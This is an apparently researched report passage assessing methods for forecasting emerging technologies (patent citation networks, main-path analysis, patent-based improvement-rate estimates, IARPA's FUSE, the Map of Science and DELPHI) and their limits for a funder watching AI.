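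It is less clear how often applicants hide relevant patents. Lampe (2011), in *Strategic Citation*, estimated that they withhold 21% to 33% of relevant citations, and less for chemicals and drugs. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2021), in *Strategic Citation: A Reassessment*, argued that his test didn't match how courts or patent offices work, and found no evidence of withholding in more comprehensive data. Given this dispute, correcting a network for a fixed percentage of missing links would be unwise.

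There is better evidence that some applicants cite too much. In *Patent citations reexamined*, Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020) found that a small minority of applications now generate a large majority of citations, and that citing and cited patents have become considerably less similar. How much this matters depends on the weight each citation gets in a network. Acemoglu and colleagues gave each citing patent the same total weight, so one with 500 references had no more influence than one with five. Pichler and colleagues gave each citation the same weight, so patents with more references had more influence on a field's links.

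Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat found in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?* (2013) that patent examiners effectively ignore almost all the citations applicants submit and rely on those they find themselves.

References in the body of a patent are probably a better guide to what its inventors knew than the official list of citations on the front page, which most studies use. *Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025) extracted 49.5 million references from patent texts and found that only about 6% of front-page links also appeared in the text. Using a survey of patent attorneys, it estimated that a reference in the text is 19% to 44% more likely to come from the inventor than a front-page citation supplied by the applicant. But fewer than half of the patents and applications in the data had any reference to another patent in the text, so a network built from these references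 would have more gaps.

Popularity and size also create links. Valverde, Solé and colleagues found in *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks* that a patent's chance of receiving another citation is proportional to the number it already has, with an adjustment for age. A patent with 20 citations is therefore about twice as likely to gain the next one as a patent of the same age with 10. Large fields also attract more citations by chance. If a field receives 10% of all citations between fields, it would receive about 10% of another field's outgoing citations by chance. Pichler and his co-authors calculated how many citations chance would produce between each pair of fields, given the fields' sizes and the ages of their patents, and removed links that didn't clearly exceed that number. Their results barely changed, so field size probably doesn't explain them.

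Reclassification is harder to correct for. When the patent office created class 442, thousands of existing patents changed class without any change in the inventions. A forecaster using the old classes would see no fabrics field in 1991, while one using the new classes would see a field that nobody had defined at the time.

An examiner who adds a citation still records that two inventions are technically close, which may be enough to predict that two fields will grow together. But the stability of the citation matrix doesn't prove that its links follow the flow of knowledge, since stable habits among examiners and lawyers could also produce it.

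### Networks built from the wording of patents

Another response is to link fields by the text of their patents instead of by citations. In *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023) did this with the abstracts of 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021, divided into 128 sectors. They reduced words to their stems, dropped very common and very rare words, and gave more weight to words that distinguish one sector from another. They counted two sectors as close if their abstracts used similar distinctive words.

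Three invented abstracts illustrate the method. Two describe systems that predict when industrial machines will need maintenance, and the third describes an adhesive. The first two share terms such as "machine learning" and "maintenance", so the method places them close together even if neither patent cites the other.

The team then estimated how a sector's inventive output changes in the long run when its neighbours produce more. With both kinds of link in the same regression, a 1% rise in output among neighbours defined by text was associated with a 0.54% rise in the sector's output, compared with 0.11% for neighbours defined by citations. Controlling for the sector's own past patents and other internal factors removed most of the apparent effect, reducing the figures to 0.12% and 0.009%. Patent wording still seems to capture connections that citations miss.

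These regressions still rely partly on citations. The team measured output by patents weighted by the citations they later received, so the distortions in citations also affect the measure of output. The regressions also don't test forecasting, because the team estimated the relationship from the whole period and didn't hold back later years.

The bigger problem for anyone looking for upstream research, though, is that similarity has no direction. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't reveal where an idea originated. Comparing wording can also miss parts that work together but share little vocabulary, such as a transistor and a rocket propellant in the same missile.

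Fronzetti Colladon and his co-authors also warn of a problem that affects citation networks as much as text networks. A shock to technology, trade or demand can make related fields grow together, and a researcher whose regression doesn't account for the shock can mistake its effect for knowledge passing between the fields. For example, cheaper computer chips could raise patenting in speech recognition and medical imaging in the same years. Growth in one field might still predict growth in the other, but a funder who cut research on speech recognition would do nothing to slow medical imaging.

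### Hundreds of fields, but one method to decide on

The networks in these studies divide all of technology into between 36 and about 650 nodes. A decision about AI usually concerns something far smaller, such as a training method or a neural network design. In the classification that Pichler and colleagues used, most neural network patents fall under a single code, G06N, which also covers quantum computing and genetic algorithms. Competing designs for a language model would all be in the same node, along with many methods unrelated to language.

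A new method can also have too few patents to noticeably affect the count. If a field produces 10,000 patents a year and 50 of them use a new method, doubling that method's patents raises the total by 0.5%. Specialists will have known about the method for years by the time it visibly changes the field's growth rate. Many machine learning advances appear as papers or code without a patent, so they never enter the count.

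Using smaller fields would help only if citations still predicted growth in them, and the relationship seems to weaken. Acemoglu and colleagues found that 10% more expected patenting went with about 8.5% more actual patenting across 36 subcategories, but only 3% to 4% more across 353 classes. Érdi and his co-authors found that their large clusters were stable from year to year but cautioned that small ones might not be. Counts for small groups are noisier, and a few heavy citers or a reclassification can change them substantially.

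More patents don't necessarily mean more capability, so some researchers use patent networks to estimate how fast a technology's performance improves. Acemoglu and his co-authors describe what they study as normal or regular innovation and leave open whether large leaps follow the same pattern. A forecast that patenting in G06N will grow quickly could help a patent office decide how many examiners to hire, but a funder would still have to choose among the thousands of methods in that class, some of which might help attackers and others defenders.

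## Patent centrality as an estimate of how fast a technology improves

Christopher Magee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use the position of a technology's patents in the citation network to estimate how quickly the technology improves. Their method counts chains of citations, a technique two sociologists introduced in 1989 to trace the research behind DNA.

### The main path through DNA research

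In *Connectivity in a Citation Network*, Hummon and Doreian (1989) tried to identify the main line of a research literature from its citations alone. They used a network of 40 milestones in DNA research between 1820 and 1962, which an earlier team had built from 65 works cited in Isaac Asimov's 1963 history of the subject, *The Genetic Code*.

Hummon and Doreian counted how many chains of citations ran through each link. They started from Friedrich Miescher's isolation of nucleic acid in 1869 and repeatedly followed the link with the highest count. The resulting "main path" of ten milestones passes through the 1944 discovery that DNA carries genetic information and Watson and Crick's 1953 model of its structure, and ends with Nirenberg and Matthaei's work of 1961–62. Three ways of counting chains gave the same path, and 27 of the 31 milestones with any descendants in the network led onto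 it.

The path fits the accepted history well, but the test was easy. Asimov had already left out nearly all the DNA research that came to nothing, which a forecaster in 1950 could not have done. Hummon and Doreian also report that the seven milestones with the highest importance scores all lie on the path, but those scores came from citation links in the same network.

Later studies have also used hindsight to select papers. Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff (2008), in *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite-based historiograms*, collected 7,696 papers on fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules, but looked for the main path only among the 30 most cited. This method excludes new papers because they have not had time to collect enough citations.

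The DNA path omits Maurice Wilkins's X-ray work, for which he shared the Nobel Prize with Watson and Crick. In the network, that work cites none of the earlier milestones, so no chain that starts with Miescher can reach it. Hummon and Doreian suggest that new methods and concepts may often end up just off the main path in this way. This is a serious weakness for a funder, because a method brought in from another field could make a new capability possible.

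### How the counting works

One of the most popular ways to score a link today is the search path count:

search path count of a link = (number of paths into it) × (number of paths out of it)

In a made-up network of nine papers, arrows run from earlier work to later work, starting at S and ending at T. A and B each build on S, and D builds on both A and B. E builds on D, G and H each build on E, and T builds on both G and H. T also builds on X, which builds on S.

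| Link | Paths in | Paths out | Search path count |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D → E | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E → G | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S → X | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are two paths from S to D and two from E to T. Each path to D can combine with each path from E, so four complete paths use the link D → E.

The main path is the route with the highest total. The route S → A → D → E → G → T scores 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12, while the route through X scores only 2. Replacing A with B, G with H, or both also gives 12, so four routes tie. A program that reports only one of them leaves out two papers that are equally important by this measure.

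A high count also doesn't mean that a link was necessary. The counts would be the same if T had needed X but not D or E.

### Many paths are nearly as good as the main one

Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, compared the standard main path with a much simpler one, the path with the most links. They first used artificial networks whose nodes have known positions in space. They conjectured that knowledge should flow close to the straight line from start to finish, and found that both paths stayed fairly close to that line.

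Price and Evans then examined 22 real networks, including papers, US patents, court decisions, software packages and the original DNA milestones. Real networks usually have several longest paths, so they collected every node that lies on any of them. This set contained the whole standard main path in 8 of the networks and more than 80% of it in another 7. A variant of the main path uses the logarithm of each count, and the set contained all of that path in 20 of the 22 networks.

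Price and Evans conclude that the traditional methods have no advantage over the longest path. The longest path is easier to calculate, because search path counts become enormous. In the 112,861-document network behind Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, the counts along the main path add up to a 68-digit number. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker where the methods disagree, since nobody knows the right answer for a real network. For example, the set of longest paths contained only 30% of the standard main path for an Ebola vaccine and 5% for a dengue vaccine.

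Their criticism of relying on a single path is more convincing. In both the artificial and the real networks, many paths scored almost as high as the top path but passed through different documents. They recommend reporting all the nodes on longest paths. For the Ebola vaccine, that set contains 201 of 153,448 documents, which a small team could read. But for US patents, the set misses 18% of the standard main path, and the next list size they tried, 1% of the network, contains about 37,700 patents.

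The network closest to machine learning, which covers 10,352 computer science preprints up to 2017, was an outlier because the longest paths included only 10% of its main path. It has about one citation link per paper, compared with twelve in one of the physics networks. This sparsity may partly explain the result, but the statistics network is even sparser and didn't have this problem. Price and Evans suspect that the computer science network has an unusual structure and say it needs further investigation.

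### From counting paths to predicting improvement

Magee's group uses path counts to score a whole field rather than to find one route through it. *Pre-existing technological core and roots for the CRISPR breakthrough*, which applies the method to the patents behind a gene-editing tool, defines a patent's centrality by the number of paths between other patents that pass through it. A patent where many lines of invention meet therefore scores highly.

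The quantity to predict is a technology's yearly improvement rate, meaning how quickly it gets better at its job. For a battery, this could be the energy it stores per kilogram. The standard assumption is that performance grows exponentially:

performance after t years = starting performance × (1 + yearly rate)^t

*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) presented the group's earlier, simpler predictor, which combined how often later patents cited a field's patents with how quickly those citations came. This measure had a correlation of 0.76 with the improvement rate. Its drawback for early warning is that it can't be calculated until later patents have cited the field's patents.

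Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, compared several predictors of improvement rates on 30 technologies whose performance other researchers had measured over time. The most reliable was the average centrality of the patents that a technology's own patents cite. Its correlation with the logarithm of the improvement rate was about 0.8, so it accounted for about 64% (0.8²) of the variation in that logarithm.

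The reason this works is unclear. A field that draws on well-connected inventions may be able to borrow improvements from many other fields. But causation could run the other way, because a field that is improving quickly attracts inventors, whose patents add new paths through the earlier work. Centrality could be used to estimate a rate under either explanation, but a funder who wants to slow a technology down would have reason to interfere with the upstream patents only if the first is correct.

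Raw path counts would be misleading, because older patents have had longer to accumulate paths and applicants now cite far more than they used to. Triulzi and colleagues therefore compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomised versions of the citation network. A patent with 5,000 paths in the real network is more central than expected by chance if it averages 2,000 in the randomised networks, but less central than expected if it averages 8,000.

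To test the predictors, they repeatedly split the technologies at random into two groups, fitted the relationship on one group and predicted the improvement rates of the other. This is a much better test than checking how well a line fits the data used to draw it, because a predictor that works only by chance will usually fail on the technologies left out. But every split uses the same 30 technologies, so the test can't show whether the relationship holds for other kinds of technology.

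It is also not fully independent of the earlier work. Triulzi and Magee (2020) report in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* that the performance records and patent lists for 28 of the 30 domains came from previous studies. The improvement in correlation from 0.76 to 0.8 is modest, raising the share of variation explained from 58% to 64%.

### How wide the errors are

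The correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 30 technologies. In a random sample of that size, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.90, so centrality might explain anything from 38% to 81% of the variation. These technologies weren't chosen at random, since researchers could include only those with long performance records.

The error on a single forecast matters more to a funder. If centrality explains 64% of the variation, the typical error is 60% as large as the typical spread between technologies, because the square root of the unexplained 36% is 0.6. These figures apply to the logarithms of improvement rates, so the error in a rate itself is a factor. If about two-thirds of technologies have rates within a factor of 2.5 of the middle one, the typical error is a factor of 2.5^0.6, or about 1.7.

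For a technology with an estimated rate of 42.1% a year, one typical error in either direction would give the following:

| | Low | Estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement | 24% | 42% | 73% |
| Improvement over 10 years | 9 times | 34 times | 240 times |
| Time to improve 100-fold | 21 years | 13 years | 8 years |

About one technology in three would fall outside even this range. Such an estimate can separate fast-improving technologies from slow ones, but it is too imprecise to predict when a particular capability will arrive.

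### Estimates for 1,757 technologies

The main attraction of the method is that it needs only patents, whereas measuring performance by hand takes years. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, applied it to nearly the whole US patent system. They sorted the patents into 1,757 domains, each containing inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. They found these domains by looking for patents that are grouped together in both the US and the international classification (MIT News, 2021). They then estimated each domain's improvement rate from the average centrality of its patents, measured three years after grant.

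The estimates range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8% a year, for managing networks of client and server computers. Performance takes about 37 years to double at the lowest rate and more than triples every year at the highest. The number of patents in a domain had little relation to its estimated rate, so even accurate forecasts of where patenting will grow are a poor substitute for estimates of how fast technologies improve.

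Researchers have measured improvement rates for only 30 technologies, fewer than 2% of the number of domains, and the rest of the rates are extrapolations. Singh and colleagues found that the fastest domains were mostly software, but few of the 30 measured technologies were software. The method is therefore least well tested on the kind of technology with the fastest estimated improvement, which includes AI.

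### Does the method transfer to machine learning?

None of the domains that Singh and colleagues name is labelled machine learning. The closest is image analysis, which they estimate improves by 42.1% a year, doubling performance in two years or less. The patent data end in June 2015, two years before the Transformer, so the estimate describes a field that used quite different methods from today's.

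The estimate is hard to check against later progress because it isn't clear how to measure the performance of an image-analysis system. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, it has improved by 12.5%, but the number of errors has halved. Accuracy also can't grow exponentially for long, since it can't exceed 100%. Measurements of algorithmic progress in language models give rates well above 42% a year, but they track how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed result falls, so they don't show whether 42.1% a year was right for image analysis.

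The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for machine learning. *Dynamic Structures of Knowledge Production* (2025), a study of hydrogen patents, points out that the structure of citations can determine a constant improvement rate only if that structure keeps reproducing itself. This is plausible for a mature industry that refines one design, but less so for AI, where researchers switched much of the field to deep neural networks after 2012 and then to Transformers. A rate estimated before either switch would be based on the old citation pattern, although researchers built on different work afterward.

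Patents also cover machine learning unevenly. Companies patent some important methods, such as the Transformer, for which Google obtained a US patent. But many researchers publish their methods instead, and companies can keep valuable training techniques secret. US law also makes some machine learning methods hard to patent, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable.

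Where a patent exists, it usually appears late. The US patent office generally publishes an application 18 months after its first filing, and the centrality measure that Singh and colleagues used can't be calculated until three years after grant. Google's researchers published their paper on the Transformer in June 2017 and the company received a patent on it in October 2019, so the measure would have been available in October 2022. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model built on the Transformer, more than two years earlier.

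Better statistics could shorten part of this delay. In *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2018) adjusted each patent's centrality for its age, which let them identify significant patents earlier than with ordinary citation counts. They also found that patents gather citations considerably more slowly than papers do, which makes important patents harder to spot early. Because machine learning researchers publish most of their work as papers anyway, this is a good reason to start with papers when studying that field.

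The estimates might still help a funder decide which broad areas deserve closer study, because a domain's rate doesn't depend on catching any one patent early. Benson and Magee's results suggest that fast-improving domains tend to stay fast for a decade, and if they do, old patents could guide that decision. But the rate is an average over all the patents in a domain, so it can't show which method is responsible for the improvement or identify an enabling advance.

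### Why a fast-improving field may not be dangerous

A government that prioritized fields by their estimated improvement rates would worry most about client and server software, at 228.8%. It would rank biological synthesis, at 5.6%, far below image analysis, even though biological synthesis is much more directly relevant to biological weapons.

The ranking goes wrong because danger depends on how close a technology is to a harmful threshold as well as how fast it is improving. Suppose one technology is already at 90% of the performance an attacker needs and improves by 5.6% a year, so it reaches the threshold in about two years. Another is at 1% of the required performance and improves by 42.1% a year, so it takes about 13 years. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster has to know what performance the attacker needs and how well the technology works now, and the citation network contains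 neither figure.

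## Government early-warning systems built on the research literature

US intelligence agencies have paid researchers to build systems that scan the world's papers and patents and warn of new technical capabilities. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for those agencies, ran a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) from 2011 to 2017. FUSE's founding manager, Dewey Murdick, later started Georgetown University's Map of Science, a public tool that forecasts which research areas will grow.

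### What the agencies wanted

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, studied the problem for defence and intelligence sponsors. Its 2010 report, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, explains that the sponsors wanted to know about disruptive technologies that might emerge in 10 to 20 years, because military planning and procurement are slow. Existing forecasts relied heavily on workshops and surveys of Western experts, most of them over 40.

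The committee was most interested in technologies that people rarely mention, since traditional methods probably catch the popular ones already. This is a problem for methods that need many citations to detect a technology. The committee also expected some of the most disruptive effects to come from combining two or more well-understood technologies, none of which need look new.

It wrote that warnings were meant to prevent surprise and help people adapt their investments, and that they "cannot justify the suppression of knowledge", which it thought impossible anyway. False alarms do less harm in such a system than in one used to restrict research.

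The National Research Council also proposed judging a forecast by whether it led to better decisions, since nobody can tell in advance whether it is accurate. This standard is sensible but very hard to apply, because it requires knowing what the decision-makers would have done without the forecast.

### What the FUSE systems read and counted

The programme's basic hypothesis was that emerging technologies leave "discernible traces" in public papers and patents, according to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*. IARPA wanted software that would automatically pick out promising areas, including ones nobody had asked about, and show analysts the evidence. It aimed for forecasts two to five years ahead, compared with the 10 to 20 years the earlier sponsors had wanted. Teams led by BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and SRI International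 won the contracts, as reported in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's press release *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery of Emerging Technical Capabilities* (2011).

BAE's system, ARBITER, processed US and Chinese patents and about 40 million records of scientific papers. *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, describes more than 200 indicators. Some count the inventors or organisations that use a technical term each year. Others depend on how people write about it. For example, phrases saying that somebody "used" a technique suggest that it is mature, while frequent contrasts with existing research suggest that it may be at an early stage. A statistical model called a Bayesian network then combined 30 to 50 of these indicators to estimate the probability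 that use of the term would rise sharply.

To test the system, the team gave it patents up to a certain year and checked how often each term appeared three years later. For English patents, recall and precision were both about one half. For Chinese patents, recall was 47% and precision 61%. Babko-Malaya and colleagues think the higher precision is most likely due to a larger share of the Chinese terms becoming prominent, which would raise precision even if the forecasting were no better. Indicators of how quickly a term's use was already growing were the most closely related to its future use.

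Columbia's team also predicted the spread of terms. McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, used the full text of 3.8 million articles and 48 million shorter records containing abstracts, authors and citations. Full text gave better predictions than the shorter records, even when there were far more shorter records, and combining the two gave the best predictions. In the team's example, the system correctly predicted from 1997–2003 articles that "microRNA" would become more prominent in 2004–2007.

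That example also shows a limit of tracking words. Biologists described the first microRNA in 1993, but the name dates only from 2001. The Columbia system searched titles and abstracts for exact matches and did not account for synonyms, so it would have missed the first eight years of work.

### A benchmark borrowed from weather forecasting

FUSE's main difficulty was deciding what counted as success. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, recall that the programme compared its rankings with expert opinion and with later use of terms, and scored them in many different ways. Small counts produced erratic growth rates, results depended on the threshold for "emerging", and information from the future leaked into the training data.

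After consulting potential users, the programme settled on a comparison with forecasts of major storms three days ahead. About one storm warning in three is right, and forecasters catch about half of the storms. Both figures go into a single score, the critical success index:

critical success index = correct warnings ÷ (correct warnings + false alarms + missed cases)

If there are 100 storms and forecasters issue 150 warnings, 50 of them correct, the index is 50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%. Unlike overall accuracy, it doesn't count the many days when forecasters correctly predicted no storm.

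IARPA doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the four teams on this benchmark, or a list of the technologies FUSE flagged and what became of them. Without that list, we can't tell whether FUSE ever warned of an important capability before specialists noticed it. The teams' own papers show that software can predict which terms will become more common, which is a much easier task.

### How the Map of Science groups papers

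The *Map of Science* sorts hundreds of millions of publications into over 91,000 research clusters, groups of closely linked papers treated as one research area. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The Leiden algorithm tries many ways of dividing the network into clusters, searching for the one with the highest modularity, meaning that links fall within clusters much more often than they would by chance. The links were originally citations. Since December 2025 they have also included similarity between titles and abstracts, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the clusters.

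Different runs of the algorithm can put the same paper in different clusters. To make the result more stable, ETO first forms clusters without weakly connected papers or papers less than 1,000 days old, then dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 papers. It then adds each unassigned paper to the cluster it is most strongly linked to. For example, a new paper with eight links to a robot navigation cluster and three links to a language model cluster would join the navigation cluster.

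ETO last rebuilt the clusters in December 2025, so papers published after about March 2023 had no part in defining them. Any completely new line of work started since then can appear on the Map only as growth in one or more older clusters.

### What counts as extreme growth

The Map's forecasts use a definition from Klavans and colleagues, who measured a cluster's share of all papers published in a year instead of its raw count. They compared its share three years after the forecast with its highest share up to the time of the forecast:

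annual growth = (share in target year ÷ share in peak year)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

A cluster's growth is "extreme" if its share of papers rises by more than 8% a year, measured from its previous peak to three years after the forecast. If a cluster is at its peak of 100 papers per million at the time of the forecast, it must exceed 126 per million three years later, because 1.08³ is about 1.26. If it reached that peak two years before the forecast, it must exceed about 147, because five years will have passed. Measuring from the peak stops a cluster from qualifying just by recovering from a dip.

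The 8% threshold comes from business analysis, where analysts traditionally treat markets that grow by more than 10% a year as especially promising. The total number of papers grows by about 2% a year, so 8% growth in share is roughly 10% growth in papers. The choice had nothing to do with whether research above the threshold was more likely to enable something.

Extreme growth is rare. Of 27,302 clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, 1,177 (4.3%) met the definition. Most of those were at their highest share so far in 2013. A forecaster who used only that criterion to flag clusters would have had 18% precision and 82% recall.

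Klavans and colleagues did better with a score based on how long ago a cluster peaked, how recent its papers are, whether its authors have begun citing newer work, and how many of its papers appear in leading journals. Forecasts from 2014 met the FUSE benchmark in six of nine broad fields. In computing, precision was 43% and recall 65%.

These tests made the method look somewhat better than it was. The team issued 1.5 times as many warnings as there were clusters that later grew that fast, and nobody could have known that number of clusters in 2014. They had also fitted the score's weights to outcomes from the 2013 and 2014 forecasts, but this probably made little difference because there were only four weights and over 160,000 cases.

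Eight of the ten computing clusters ranked highest in 2014 did grow that fast, including the internet of things and software-defined networks. None of the ten was about neural networks, even though deep learning was already transforming image recognition. The method flagged about 258 computing clusters, so some neural network clusters may have been lower on the list. By 2018 the top ten for AI included convolutional neural networks, but that cluster already had 4,238 papers, so it would have been easy to find without a warning system.

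### The first model was right about one time in ten

In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (2021), Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues adapted the score for the Map of Science. They kept the same weights but replaced one of the four measures with how recently other papers had cited the cluster. They ranked the 55,975 clusters with at least 20 papers in the past year and flagged the top 2,000. In backtests on three periods between 2014 and 2019, the critical success index averaged 17%, below the FUSE benchmark. For AI clusters it averaged 19% but ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because different runs of the clustering algorithm produced different AI clusters. A funder's list of warnings could therefore have depended a good deal on chance.

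The model did worse in use. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that the model's precision was only about 10%. Its critical success index, which can't exceed precision, was therefore also at most about 10%. The pandemic disrupted publishing during the period of the first forecasts, which may explain some of the drop.

| Forecast | Clusters with extreme growth | Precision | Precision ÷ base rate |
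|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every cluster at its peak, 2013 | 4.3% | 18% | 4.2 |
| Klavans and colleagues, computing, 2014 | 5.3% | 43% | 8.1 |
| Klavans and colleagues, infectious disease, 2014 | 2.2% | 31% | 14 |
| First Map of Science model, in use | Under 9% | About 10% | At least 1.1 |

The base rate in the last row comes from the data ETO used to build its newer model, in which fewer than 9% of clusters had extreme growth. If the rate was similar for the clusters the old model covered, picking clusters at random would have worked almost as well as the old model. If the rate was closer to the 4.3% of 2013, the old model was slightly more than twice as good as chance. The crude rule of flagging every cluster at its peak had a better record than the old model, though on different data.

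The infectious disease forecasts missed the FUSE benchmark of 33% precision but improved the most on chance, because extreme growth was so rare in that field. A fixed precision target is much harder to meet when there are fewer cases to find. The forecasts' precision was calculated from only 29 warnings, nine of them correct, so it could easily have been quite different.

In 2020 the first model flagged 161 of 600 AI clusters. Two of them, text completion and neural conversation models, are close to the research behind today's chatbots, but the list also included hate speech detection, soft robotics and depth estimation. At 10% precision, only about 16 of the 161 would have grown extremely fast, although the model may have done better on AI than on other fields. A funder would have had no particular reason to pick out the two clusters that now look important.

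### The 2026 model and its test

In 2026 ETO replaced the four-factor model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, such as its publication history, its age, its share of preprints and review articles, and the number of countries collaborating. ETO reports "huge gains in predictive power" on its test data, but the new forecasts are harder to explain. FUSE had treated explanation as essential, and *Explaining Scientific and Technical Emergence Forecasting* (Michaelis, McGuinness and colleagues, 2014) describes tools built to let analysts inspect the evidence behind a prediction. CSET had chosen its first model partly because it was easy to explain.

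ETO trained the network on forecasts dated from 2015 to 2022, whose outcomes were known by 2025. It used 80% of the clusters for training and kept the other 20% for testing, so that the network couldn't score well by memorising a particular cluster's history. But both groups cover the same years, so the evaluation is not a backtest.

If a test cluster is about image generation and the forecast is dated 2022, the training data include other AI clusters from 2022 and their growth by 2025. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew many researchers into AI, and the network could learn from the training clusters that similar areas were about to grow rapidly. A forecaster at the end of 2022 didn't have that growth data. The latest three-year outcomes available then were for forecasts made in 2019, so a backtest would train on forecasts from 2015 to 2019 and test on those from 2022.

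ETO formed the clusters long after most of the forecast dates, which also introduces hindsight. Klavans and colleagues found signs of this problem in their own data. In one of their networks, at least 5% of clusters had extreme growth when the forecast date was three or more years before they built the network, but the share fell steeply for later dates. They suggested that the algorithm may be unable to identify a small new area with only a year or two of history. With more years of data, it can separate out the small areas that later took off, which makes early growth look more common and possibly easier to predict. They proposed building clusters from data up to 2013 and then adding one year at a time, without using any later data.

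ETO's gains may well be real, since 141 features contain more information than four. But the first model also looked better in backtests than in use, and those tests at least kept events in chronological order. The forecasts ETO made in July 2026 cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can score them fully until 2029.

### How old the data are

A forecast can also arrive late because of publication lag, the delay between doing research and seeing it appear in a database. Rahkovsky and colleagues assumed that a paper takes about 150 days after publication to appear. For the July 2026 update, ETO used papers only up to the end of 2025, so more than six months of the three-year forecast period had already passed. In its *Documentation* for the Map, ETO advises caution with data from the last one or two years.

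These delays add up. Suppose a laboratory makes an important advance in January 2025 and publishes it in April, and other groups publish work based on it that autumn. The first forecast that could reflect their interest would come in July 2026, 18 months after the advance. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

The Map leaves out unpublished work and papers available only in China-based journals. The 2021 version drew on a large Chinese database, so coverage of those journals has become worse.

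Forecasting further ahead would allow for these delays, but Klavans and colleagues doubt it would work. They think three or four years is the best range for such methods, because the structure of research changes too much over longer periods.

### Growth often follows the advance

Even a perfect growth forecast could miss the enabling advance. Klavans and colleagues give the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In 2004 researchers discovered a scalable way to make it. Over the next several years, many scientists moved into graphene research from related areas, such as carbon nanotubes, and some of those areas then shrank. The growth was largely a response to the new method, so a forecaster who correctly predicted it in 2005 would have been too late to affect the discovery.

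Clusters, like patent fields, can also grow simply because of new funding, and a very important cluster can stay small if few people have the equipment or computing power to do the research.

ETO names two AI clusters for which its new model forecasts extreme growth, "Vision Language Models for Robotic Control" and "Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Space Exploration". A language model writes the titles, so they may not describe the clusters accurately. Both clusters were already in the top 1% for recent growth, so specialists in them presumably knew they were growing quickly. The first could matter for autonomous weapons as well as factory robots, but a forecast of more papers doesn't indicate which use will come first or whether the robots will work well.

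CSET's own researchers are cautious about what the Map can do. Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, write that "data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions" and propose using the clusters to start a discussion among experts. In a trial, they began with the 34,387 clusters containing papers by authors linked to the Defense Department and narrowed them to a short list of AI clusters whose papers were often cited in other research areas. They gave the list to AI researchers who had worked with the department. Probasco and Schoeberl judged that experts could review 20 clusters at most, so a list of 161 flagged AI clusters would need much more sorting before experts could discuss it properly.

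### Predicting what a technology will do

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has a programme, Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO), with aims closer to what a funder needs. APTO has awarded up to $51.4 million over five years to Northwestern University, the University of Chicago and three companies: Artemis Intelligence, Insilicom and Macrocosm. Their models are meant to predict what a technology will be able to do, how much of it people will produce and how widely they will use it, over periods from a few years to decades.

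The models are also supposed to identify which investments would change those outcomes. This requires estimating what would happen with and without the money, which neither FUSE nor the Map of Science attempted. NSF wants to speed up technologies that matter for US security and prosperity, but a funder could in principle use the same estimates to decide which technologies to delay. NSF's announcement of the awards states these goals but includes no forecasts or accuracy scores, so it is not yet evidence that such models can work.

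## Machine-learned forecasts of which papers and ideas will matter

The Map of Science forecasts growth for clusters that already contain at least 50 papers. Other researchers have trained models that make earlier and more detailed forecasts, starting from a single recent paper or from two ideas that have not yet appeared in the same paper. These models predict how much attention the work will get, often quite well, but none of them learned to predict what the work would enable anyone to do.

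### Papers that will be central in five years

*Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (Weis and Jacobson, 2021) describes DELPHI, a model for biotechnology. Its data, from 42 journals between 1980 and 2019, form a network of papers, authors, institutions and other items, with 7.8 million nodes and 201 million links. The model learned from almost 1.7 million papers, using 29 features such as authorship, journal and citations, according to *Artificial intelligence tool predicts 'seminal' research* (Times Higher Education, 2021).

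DELPHI predicts whether a paper will be in the top 5% for centrality five years after publication. Centrality here measures how well connected the paper is in the network, adjusted for its age. MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* explains that the model searches for papers whose influence spreads beyond their own specialty. Two papers could have 20 citations each, but one may be cited only by a few neighbouring laboratories and the other by researchers in several fields.

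In a blinded test on past research, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014, in some cases within a year of publication. That is high recall, but with only 20 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. The test doesn't show how many other papers a funder would have had to read. If DELPHI flags as many papers as the target contains, it would flag 85,000, or 5% of 1.7 million.

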